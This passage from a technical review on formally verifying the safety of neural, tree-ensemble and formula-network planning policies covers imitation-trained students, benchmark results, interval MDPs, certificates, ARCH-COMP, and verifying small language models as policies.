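Researchers have also compared different kinds of policy on the same task, as Jain and colleagues did in 2024 for tree ensembles under the worst-case requirement. Each decision tree in an ensemble compares one variable after another with fixed numbers until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score for every action. The policy adds up the scores from all the trees and selects the action with the highest total. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, by Schubert and Höller, includes an example in which three trees give two actions the scores (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5). The totals are 12 and 14, so the policy selects the second action.

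Jain and colleagues trained the trees by imitation. For the whole-number tasks, they ran a neural policy, the teacher, from 5,000 random start states and recorded its score for every action in each state it visited. They then trained the tree ensemble, the student, to reproduce these scores. In almost all cases, the student chose the same action as its teacher in nearly every state and reached the goal about as often. The exception was Beluga, a task where a state is unsafe when all the storage racks are full, and for which good students were sometimes hard to train.

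The trees were usually much faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. The verifier proved several students safe, some within seconds, although it could not finish verifying their teachers in 12 hours. Trees are easier to analyse because they only compare variables with fixed numbers, so the states in which a policy selects a given action form a collection of boxes. Schubert and Höller represent these boxes as binary decision diagrams and follow whole sets of states at once. They report that this method verifies more tree policies than predicate abstraction does, and in less time.

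Imitation can also remove a fault by accident. In Turtlebot, one neural teacher drove into the wall, but its tree students rotated at the last step and were safe. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, because nothing in the training rewarded the students for differing from their teacher. The proportion of safe students on the other tasks doesn't show how often imitation produces a safe policy, because the researchers had discarded all teachers and students that were unsafe in simulation.

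### How a formula neural network chooses an action

Each formula neural network that Putrich and colleagues tested in 2026 chooses an action in three steps:

1. It turns the state into a list of true-or-false features, such as "speed ≥ 2".
2. Each hidden neuron combines some of these features, either with "and" or with "or". Training gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1 for each neuron, and the neuron uses the features whose weight is at least 0.5.
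3. Each action has a basic score, to which the network adds a positive or negative amount for every formula that is true. The policy selects the action with the highest score among those that can be executed.

Suppose a truck's network has the features "speed ≥ 2", "at most five locations left" and "no packages on board". One neuron forms a formula by joining the first two with "and", and another forms a second formula by joining the last two with "or". The score for accelerating starts at 1, loses 2 if the first formula is true and gains 0.5 if the second is. The score for braking starts at 0 and gains 2 if the first formula is true. At speed 3 with four locations left, both formulas are true, so accelerating scores −0.5, braking scores 2, and the truck brakes. At speed 3 with ten locations left and no packages, only the second formula is true, so accelerating scores 1.5, braking scores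 0, and the truck accelerates.

Training such a network is awkward because a tiny change in a weight, from 0.49 to 0.51, adds a feature to a formula. The training program therefore uses a smooth approximation of the formulas to decide how to adjust the weights, although the network itself calculates with true and false values.

Putrich and colleagues compared two sets of features. The first, one-hot encoding, has a separate feature for every value of every variable. If speed runs from 0 to 10, a formula needs nine of these features to express "speed ≥ 2". The second set consists of conditions that already appear in the JANI model's guards and in its goal and unsafety conditions. The second set made the formulas much shorter.

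Putrich and colleagues also compared two ways of imitating a neural teacher. A classification student learns only which action the teacher selects, while a regression student learns the teacher's score for every action. If the teacher scores braking at 0.9, coasting at 0.8 and accelerating at −8, the classification student learns to brake, while the regression student also learns that accelerating would be disastrous. They suggest that this extra information is why regression preserves safety better. However, the regression student has to reproduce the scores accurately. If it overestimates the score for coasting by 0.2, it coasts where the teacher would brake.

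### Students and teachers on 26 instances

The table gives averages over all 26 instances. For each instance, the researchers chose the student with the best verification result, then the one with the highest goal rate. The limits were 24 hours and 16 GB.

| Policy and features | Conditions per formula | Runs reaching the goal | Unsafe runs | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
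| Neural teacher | – | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Classification, one-hot | 47 | 81% | 6% | 0 | 7 | 19 |
| Classification, JANI conditions | 6 | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Regression, one-hot | 65 | 52% | 18% | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| Regression, JANI conditions | 8 | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The classification students performed about as well as their teachers on average, but results varied by instance. When the researchers chose students by goal rate, the best classification student for the largest deterministic one-way line reached the goal in 89% of runs and an unsafe state in 10%, compared with 69% and 30% for its teacher. On the largest icy one-way line with parking, the student's goal rate was 13 percentage points higher than its teacher's, but its rate of unsafe runs was also 10 points higher, so whether it is an improvement depends on how bad an accident is.

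Regression students did much worse on many driving tasks. On the smallest icy two-way line, the teacher reached the goal in 93% of runs and the best regression student in only 23%. The student hardly ever reached an unsafe state, so most of its runs must have ended without reaching either the goal or an unsafe state.

Verification finished for 5 of the 26 teachers, compared with 12 classification students and 16 regression students. The two largest drops in running time were from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 seconds to 43, both for regression students that the verifier proved safe.

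These counts favour the students, because each student had 12 versions (two sets of features, two learning rates and three network widths) and an instance counts as finished if any of them got a verdict. There was only one teacher per instance. The faster times still suggest that formula networks are easier to verify, but the gap would probably be smaller with 12 teachers per instance.

The verifier proved a regression student for Transport safe although its teacher was unsafe. The teacher failed in fewer than 1% of simulated runs, so the student could copy nearly all of its behaviour and still act differently in the few states that led to failure. The regression student that reached the goal most often on this task did so in about 94% of runs, compared with 98% for the teacher, but it may not be the one proved safe. Imitation can also lose safety, since the verifier proved four teachers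 safe but only one classification student.

### Sampling and proof on the same policies

The verifier proved four of the 26 teachers safe and one unsafe, and left 21 undecided. Simulation found an unsafe run for 18 of those 21, so 19 teachers are known to be unsafe and the safety of three is still unknown.

The simulated failure rates match this count. Nineteen teachers had at least one unsafe run and seven had none, so the seven must be the four proved safe and the three still open. For these teachers, the verifier found no failure that simulation had missed, but it added the four proofs of safety, which simulation can't provide. If the teachers' rates come from 50,000 sampled start states, as the students' do, each of the three open teachers has an average failure rate of at most about 0.006%, at 95% confidence. Any of the three could still fail every time from some rare start state.

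All 19 unsafe teachers get the same worst-case verdict, but eight failed in fewer than 1% of runs and one failed in 48%.

### Two sets of results for Blocksworld

The results for Blocksworld appear to conflict. In 2025, Jain and colleagues tried to provoke failures by fuzzing and found no unsafe run in any Blocksworld instance. Putrich and colleagues' four Blocksworld teachers also had no unsafe runs. But Vinzent and colleagues proved that every Blocksworld policy they examined has an unsafety probability of at least 0.17.

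The difference comes from what happens when a move fails. Jain and colleagues tested policies from the earlier benchmarks, where a failed move only raises a cost. In the 2026 model of Vinzent and colleagues, a dropped block can make the state unsafe. The same network can therefore be safe in one model and unsafe in the other.

The earlier proofs support this explanation. In 2023, the worst-case verifier proved all three cost-ignoring four-block networks safe. In the 2026 model, what appear to be the same networks have unsafety probabilities of about 0.4, 0.26 and 0.18. The cost-ignoring eight-block network with 16 neurons per layer was also proved safe earlier, but its unsafety probability in the 2026 model is above 0.95.

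Bad luck in the search can't explain the difference. If the four-block task still has the 14 start states that the 2022 rules allow, a random run begins in the worst one with probability 1/14. For the safest network, a run from that state is unsafe with probability at least 0.17, so at least 1.2% of all runs would be unsafe. The chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 ordinary simulated runs would be about 1 in 200,000.

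### Comparing policies fairly

A fair comparison tests both policies on the same model, with the same unsafety condition and start condition. A policy's unsafety probability is the one for its worst start state, so excluding difficult start states can make the policy look safer without changing it. For example, on the bridge without the icy plank, the unsafety probability of always advancing drops from 0.74 to 0.49 if runs can start only from i = 4 onwards.

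Policies must also be compared against the same bound, preferably one chosen before the results are known. The three four-block networks that ignore costs and have no filter all pass a bound of 0.5 and all fail a bound of 0.1. Only the smallest fails at 0.3, and only the largest passes at 0.2. Publishing the intervals lets readers apply their own bound.

Comparisons have to report timeouts, because the policies that a verifier can finish checking are not a random sample. In the results of Putrich and colleagues, the verifier finished checking 5 teachers and proved 4 of them safe (80%), while it finished checking 16 regression students and proved only 4 safe (25%). At least 19 of all 26 teachers were unsafe, but leaving out the timeouts would make the teachers look much safer than the students.

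Safety results should be reported with the goal rate. Vinzent and colleagues don't list goal rates with their intervals, so it is unclear whether their safer networks also complete the task. In 2024, Jain and colleagues left out the 8-puzzle because the networks from 2022 never reached the goal, and they reported the same problem with the original Transport networks. If the 2026 results use those networks, 12 of the 32 intervals describe policies that never reach the goal.

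## How far the results carry beyond these benchmarks

Each interval in the previous section applies to one network in one model. An engineer with a different robot will have different failure rates, probably some variables that aren't whole numbers, and perhaps a much larger network. Most of the published evidence also comes from the group that wrote the verifier.

### Ranges instead of fixed failure probabilities

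The benchmark designers chose the failure probabilities by hand, so a proof holds only for those values. An interval Markov decision process instead gives each outcome a range of probabilities. The adversary, which already picks among operators, then also picks probabilities within these ranges that add up to 1. If the policy meets the bound under the worst choice, it meets the bound for every set of probabilities the ranges allow.

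Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find the worst case with robust value iteration, which looks for the most dangerous probabilities at every update. Suppose a lift has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Allowed probability | Risk from there on | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in the hand | 0.80–0.90 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Nothing happens | 0.05–0.15 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
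| Block drops, unsafe | 0.02–0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The lowest allowed probabilities add up to 0.87, leaving 0.13 to distribute. The most dangerous outcome gets 0.08 of this, the most its range allows, and the next most dangerous gets the other 0.05. The risk of the lift is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.20, compared with 0.155 for fixed probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05.

If a move can only succeed or fail, the worst probability of failure is always at one end of the range. A modeller can already express such a range in JANI as two operators with the same label, one for each end. The earlier three-move example, in which the adversary chose a drop probability of either 0.1 or 0.2, therefore also covers every value in between. The 2026 verifier of Vinzent and colleagues accepts operators that share a label, so it could check such ranges without modification, though the models would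 need more operators.

### Getting the ranges from data

The ranges usually come from repeated trials. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a Clopper-Pearson interval for every transition. The table applies the same kind of interval to the three-move policy, which becomes unsafe at the second drop, under the assumption that every move has the same drop probability.

| Drops observed | 95% interval for the drop probability | Highest unsafety probability | Safe for p_u = 0.05? |
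|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 trials | 0.05–0.18 | 0.082 | Not shown |
| 30 in 300 trials | 0.07–0.14 | 0.053 | Not shown |
| 100 in 1,000 trials | 0.08–0.12 | 0.040 | Yes |

A thousand trials are feasible for a gripper, but a task with many different moves would need a thousand for each move. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed by letting several transitions depend on the same unknown parameter. If an engineer tests three moves 100 times each and treats them separately, the first row of the table applies at best. If the same gripper carries out all three moves and one parameter describes the gripper, the engineer can pool the trials and use the second row. Schnitzer and colleagues obtained much tighter estimates this way than with separate intervals, but the resulting models are harder to solve, so they had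 to use conservative approximations.

Trials can't show that an outcome is impossible. If a hand has never knocked over a neighbouring stack in 1,000 lifts, the true probability could still be about 0.003. *Robust Shielding* mentions a common workaround: assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that probability ranges that include zero also complicate the verification of general requirements on infinite runs, because they turn it into a kind of game and require special automata.

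More trials don't solve the problem of failures that share a cause, such as a worn gripper, because they only make the estimate of the average failure rate more precise.

Recent work with uncertain probabilities mostly builds safe policies instead of checking finished ones. *Robust Shielding* produces a shield, a filter that blocks an agent's dangerous actions, and proves with a stated confidence that the shield also works in the unknown true model. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) computes a policy from data and guarantees, with probability at least 1 − β, that the policy performs at least as well in reality as calculated. Neither verifies a trained planning network under uncertain failure rates.

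Bacci and Parker verified trained networks with interval models in 2022, but their intervals arise because the policies choose actions at random and the verifier groups similar states together. If the policy brakes with probability 0.6 in one state of a group and 0.9 in another, the group gets the range from 0.6 to 0.9. Bacci and Parker note that action failures would be easy to add.

Combining the two ideas looks feasible for small planning tasks. Once a program has queried the network in every reachable state, the network is no longer needed, and robust value iteration can run on the resulting model as it would on any other.

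### Continuous control with actions that fail

The restriction to bounded integers doesn't limit tasks like Blocksworld, because blocks and packages come in whole numbers, but speeds, angles and distances vary continuously. A modeller can round them, but then the proof covers only the rounded system. The Turtlebot task and the 2025 control tasks have real-valued variables, but their actions have deterministic outcomes.

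Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined real-valued variables with chance failures. Their model describes the physics deterministically and uses a separate fault model for the failures. When the controller selects an action, the fault model gives the probability of each sequence of actions that may result. For example, the action may fail with probability p and nothing happens, or it may "stick" and happen twice.

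From a single start state, such a controller can reach only finitely many states in k steps, so a program could calculate the failure probability directly. But there are infinitely many start states, so the verifier groups states into boxes, such as "angle between 0.1 and 0.2, speed between 0 and 0.5", and splits a box wherever the network changes its action. As in the probabilistic version of PPA, the highest failure probability among the boxes is an upper limit on the real one.

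The method was tested on a pole balanced on a cart and on a pendulum. Besides giving an upper limit on the risk that holds for all start states, it identifies regions of start states from which the risk stays below a chosen threshold. Identifying these regions would also be useful in planning, where a single bad start state makes the whole policy count as unsafe. But the guarantee covers only k steps, while the planning requirement has no time limit, so the two probabilities are not comparable.

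### Certificates for unlimited runs

A certificate can give a guarantee without a time limit and without a finite model of the system. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state and has properties that imply the requirement. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies*, use a type called a reach-avoid supermartingale. Let p be the required probability of reaching the goal without first entering an unsafe state. V must be continuous, never negative, and satisfy three conditions:

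- V is at most 1 in every start state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the goal where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For p = 0.95, the second condition requires V to be at least 20 in unsafe states. V starts at 1 or less, can't be negative, and falls by an average of ε at every step until the run reaches the goal or V reaches 20. The probability that V ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 0.05, since a higher probability would make its average value more than 1. The run also can't stay below 20 forever without reaching the goal, because the average decrease would eventually push V below zero. The run therefore reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 0.95.

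The bridge with ordinary planks gives a small example. Suppose the vehicle starts at i = 5 and always advances, and the goal is i = 7. If p is 0.6, V must be at least 2.5 in "fail".

| State | V | Expected V after the next move |
|---|---|---|
| i = 5 (start) | 1 | 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.968 |
| i = 6 | 0.56 | 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.52 |
| i = 7 (goal) | 0 | – |
| fail | 2.6 | – |

V falls on average by at least 0.03 at both i = 5 and i = 6, and the third condition does not apply to "fail" because the value of "fail" is above 2.5. The states before i = 5 can also have the value 2.6, since no run reaches them. The certificate proves that the vehicle crosses with probability at least 0.6. The true probability is 0.8², or 0.64.

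In a continuous system, Badings and colleagues train a second neural network to serve as V, and a verifier checks the conditions. If the check fails, the verifier returns the problematic states for further training. The check takes a lot of computation because it has to cover infinitely many states. The verifier divides the state space into cells, tests one point in each, and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, to cover the rest of the cell. The larger the cells, the more V has to fall at the tested point. In a system with four variables, halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 16, and the verifier also has to divide up the possible values of the random noise.

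Badings and colleagues found a way to calculate tighter Lipschitz constants and split cells only where smaller cells could help. These changes let them prove higher probabilities in less time than earlier methods.

Their technique does not transfer directly to the planning networks because it assumes that the policy's output changes gradually from state to state, whereas a planning policy can jump from "accelerate" to "brake". With whole-number variables, though, a solver could check the conditions without assuming anything about the values between states. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes using SMT solvers to confirm trained certificates and argues that certificates may avoid the rapid growth in size that affects finite abstractions. Certificates might therefore help with Transport and the 8-puzzle, where grouping states achieved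 little. However, someone would first have to find a suitable V, and the solver would have to handle two networks at once.

### Bounded uncertainty in the ARCH-COMP category

The best-known shared benchmarks for neural controllers leave out chance. ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for programs that verify continuous systems, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of its category for neural controllers. The 12 benchmarks include a car that keeps its distance, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. They represent uncertainty as sets, such as a range of start positions or a small bounded disturbance, and the tools check whether every possible run meets the requirement within a time limit of at most 40 seconds. This corresponds to worst-case safety over a limited time.

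Whether a system is proved safe can depend on assumptions about choices the policy leaves open. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a network tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may comply with any of several accelerations. For one initial rate of descent, two tools proved the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and unsafe if the pilot always picks the worst one.

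A safety proof is closely tied to its model. Three tools proved a pendulum controller safe, but the fourth, immrax, found a violation with the same network because it modelled the controller as acting continuously instead of once every 0.05 seconds.

### Larger networks and language models

The largest planning networks with a proved interval have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The ARCH-COMP controllers are bigger, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, but still far smaller than a language model, which has billions of parameters.

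Network size matters less if the verifier only queries the network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* applies the COOL-MC approach to language models. The program describes each reachable state to the language model in a text prompt, reads the chosen action from its answer, and passes the finished state-transition model to Storm. The table gives the probability of failure for five small open language models and for networks trained by reinforcement learning.

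| Policy | Frozen Lake: falls into the water | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.98 | 0 | Not finished |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.97 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

Mistral's perfect safety score on the frozen lake is another case of a model staying safe without reaching the goal. Its runs visit only four squares, while any route from the start to the goal needs at least seven. All five models were small enough to run on one ordinary computer in 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how larger or newer models would do.

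The time per query varied widely. Llama took 678 seconds for the 691 states of the stock market task, or about one second per state. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake. At Llama's rate, querying all 7,057 arrangements of six blocks would take about two hours, and all 695,417 arrangements of eight blocks about eight days. These estimates assume that the prompt leaves out the costs of moving the blocks.

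The result also depends on how the model is run. The experiments fixed the random seeds, so the same prompt always produced the same answer, and gave the model no record of earlier moves. In ordinary use, a language model often samples its answers and receives the conversation so far as input, and a proof for the fixed version would not cover a model run that way.

Proofs that analyze the inside of a network are also hard to extend to other architectures. The solvers behind PPA rely on each ReLU neuron having two simple cases. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the usual architecture of language models, as an open problem because their attention mechanism has no such structure and they respond to histories of varying length. For recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement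 Learning* (2026) estimates violations by sampling because exact worst-case proofs would take too much computation.

Graph networks would be the natural next step for planning. A network with one input per variable that is built for six blocks can't run on eight, while a graph network can process any number of objects and their relations. No work published up to October 2026 appears to prove the safety of a graph network or a transformer as the policy in these planning domains. Some papers with similar titles address different problems. *GNNVerifier* (2026) trains a graph network to check plans written by a language model, and the network outputs a score rather than a proof. *GARV* (2026) checks a robot's plan against every outcome that a description of its actions allows, but the plan is a fixed sequence of actions.

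Safety-critical decisions may not need a large network. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe that the complexity that made modern robot policies capable also limits confidence in them. An engineer could let a large model interpret camera images and leave the choice between "load" and "drive" to a small network, a tree ensemble or a formula network. The proof would then cover the choice of action, provided the large model identifies the state correctly.

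### Independent use of the suite

The Saarland group chose the tasks, trained most of the networks and wrote the main verifier. This affects comparisons, because developers notice and fix the weaknesses that their own benchmarks expose, and they know their own program better than anyone else's. It doesn't invalidate any proof, since the correctness of a "safe" verdict doesn't depend on who chose the task.

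Outside researchers have discussed the work more than they have used it. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes the 2022 experiments and criticises three restrictions: users had to supply the constraints for grouping states, most of the speed improvements work only for ReLU networks, and the method needs full access to the network and a formal model of the task. Automatic refinement now supplies the constraints, but the method still needs the model and full access to the network. Marzari and colleagues list three methods for whole runs in the main table of tools in their 2026 survey, and PPA is not among them. They also say that verification over whole runs has no standardised benchmarks.

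Schubert and Höller's symbolic search is the closest thing to a rival on the group's own tasks, but it doesn't apply to neural networks. For neural networks, the main comparison is still with general model checkers, and Vinzent and colleagues set up that comparison themselves.

### What a competition would add

In a competition, each team prepares its own tool. The ARCH-COMP teams submit their programs in a form that runs automatically on shared hardware, and the organisers publish the code. Anyone can propose benchmarks in an open forum. The results show why this is better than a comparison by one team. These are the times that three of the tools needed to prove the requirement on three benchmarks:

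| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |

If the CORA team had published only its quadrotor results and the CROWN-Reach team only its pendulum results, each would have looked far ahead of the other. Keeping the benchmarks and hardware unchanged also makes progress easier to see. JuliaReach's time on the pendulum fell from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 minutes in 2026 after its developers rewrote part of the program.

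Only four tools took part in the 2026 competition, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks involved compromises that may favour some of them. The benchmark set has no standard file format, so each team reads the requirements from a plain text file and can interpret them differently, as immrax did.

The planning suite has an advantage here because its tasks are already written in JANI. An organiser would still have to gather the models and networks from their separate releases, choose one version of each unsafety condition, and add tasks and networks that the Saarland group has not seen. The developers of Storm or COOL-MC could then query the networks directly, which might show whether the Blocksworld instances need a specialised verifier.
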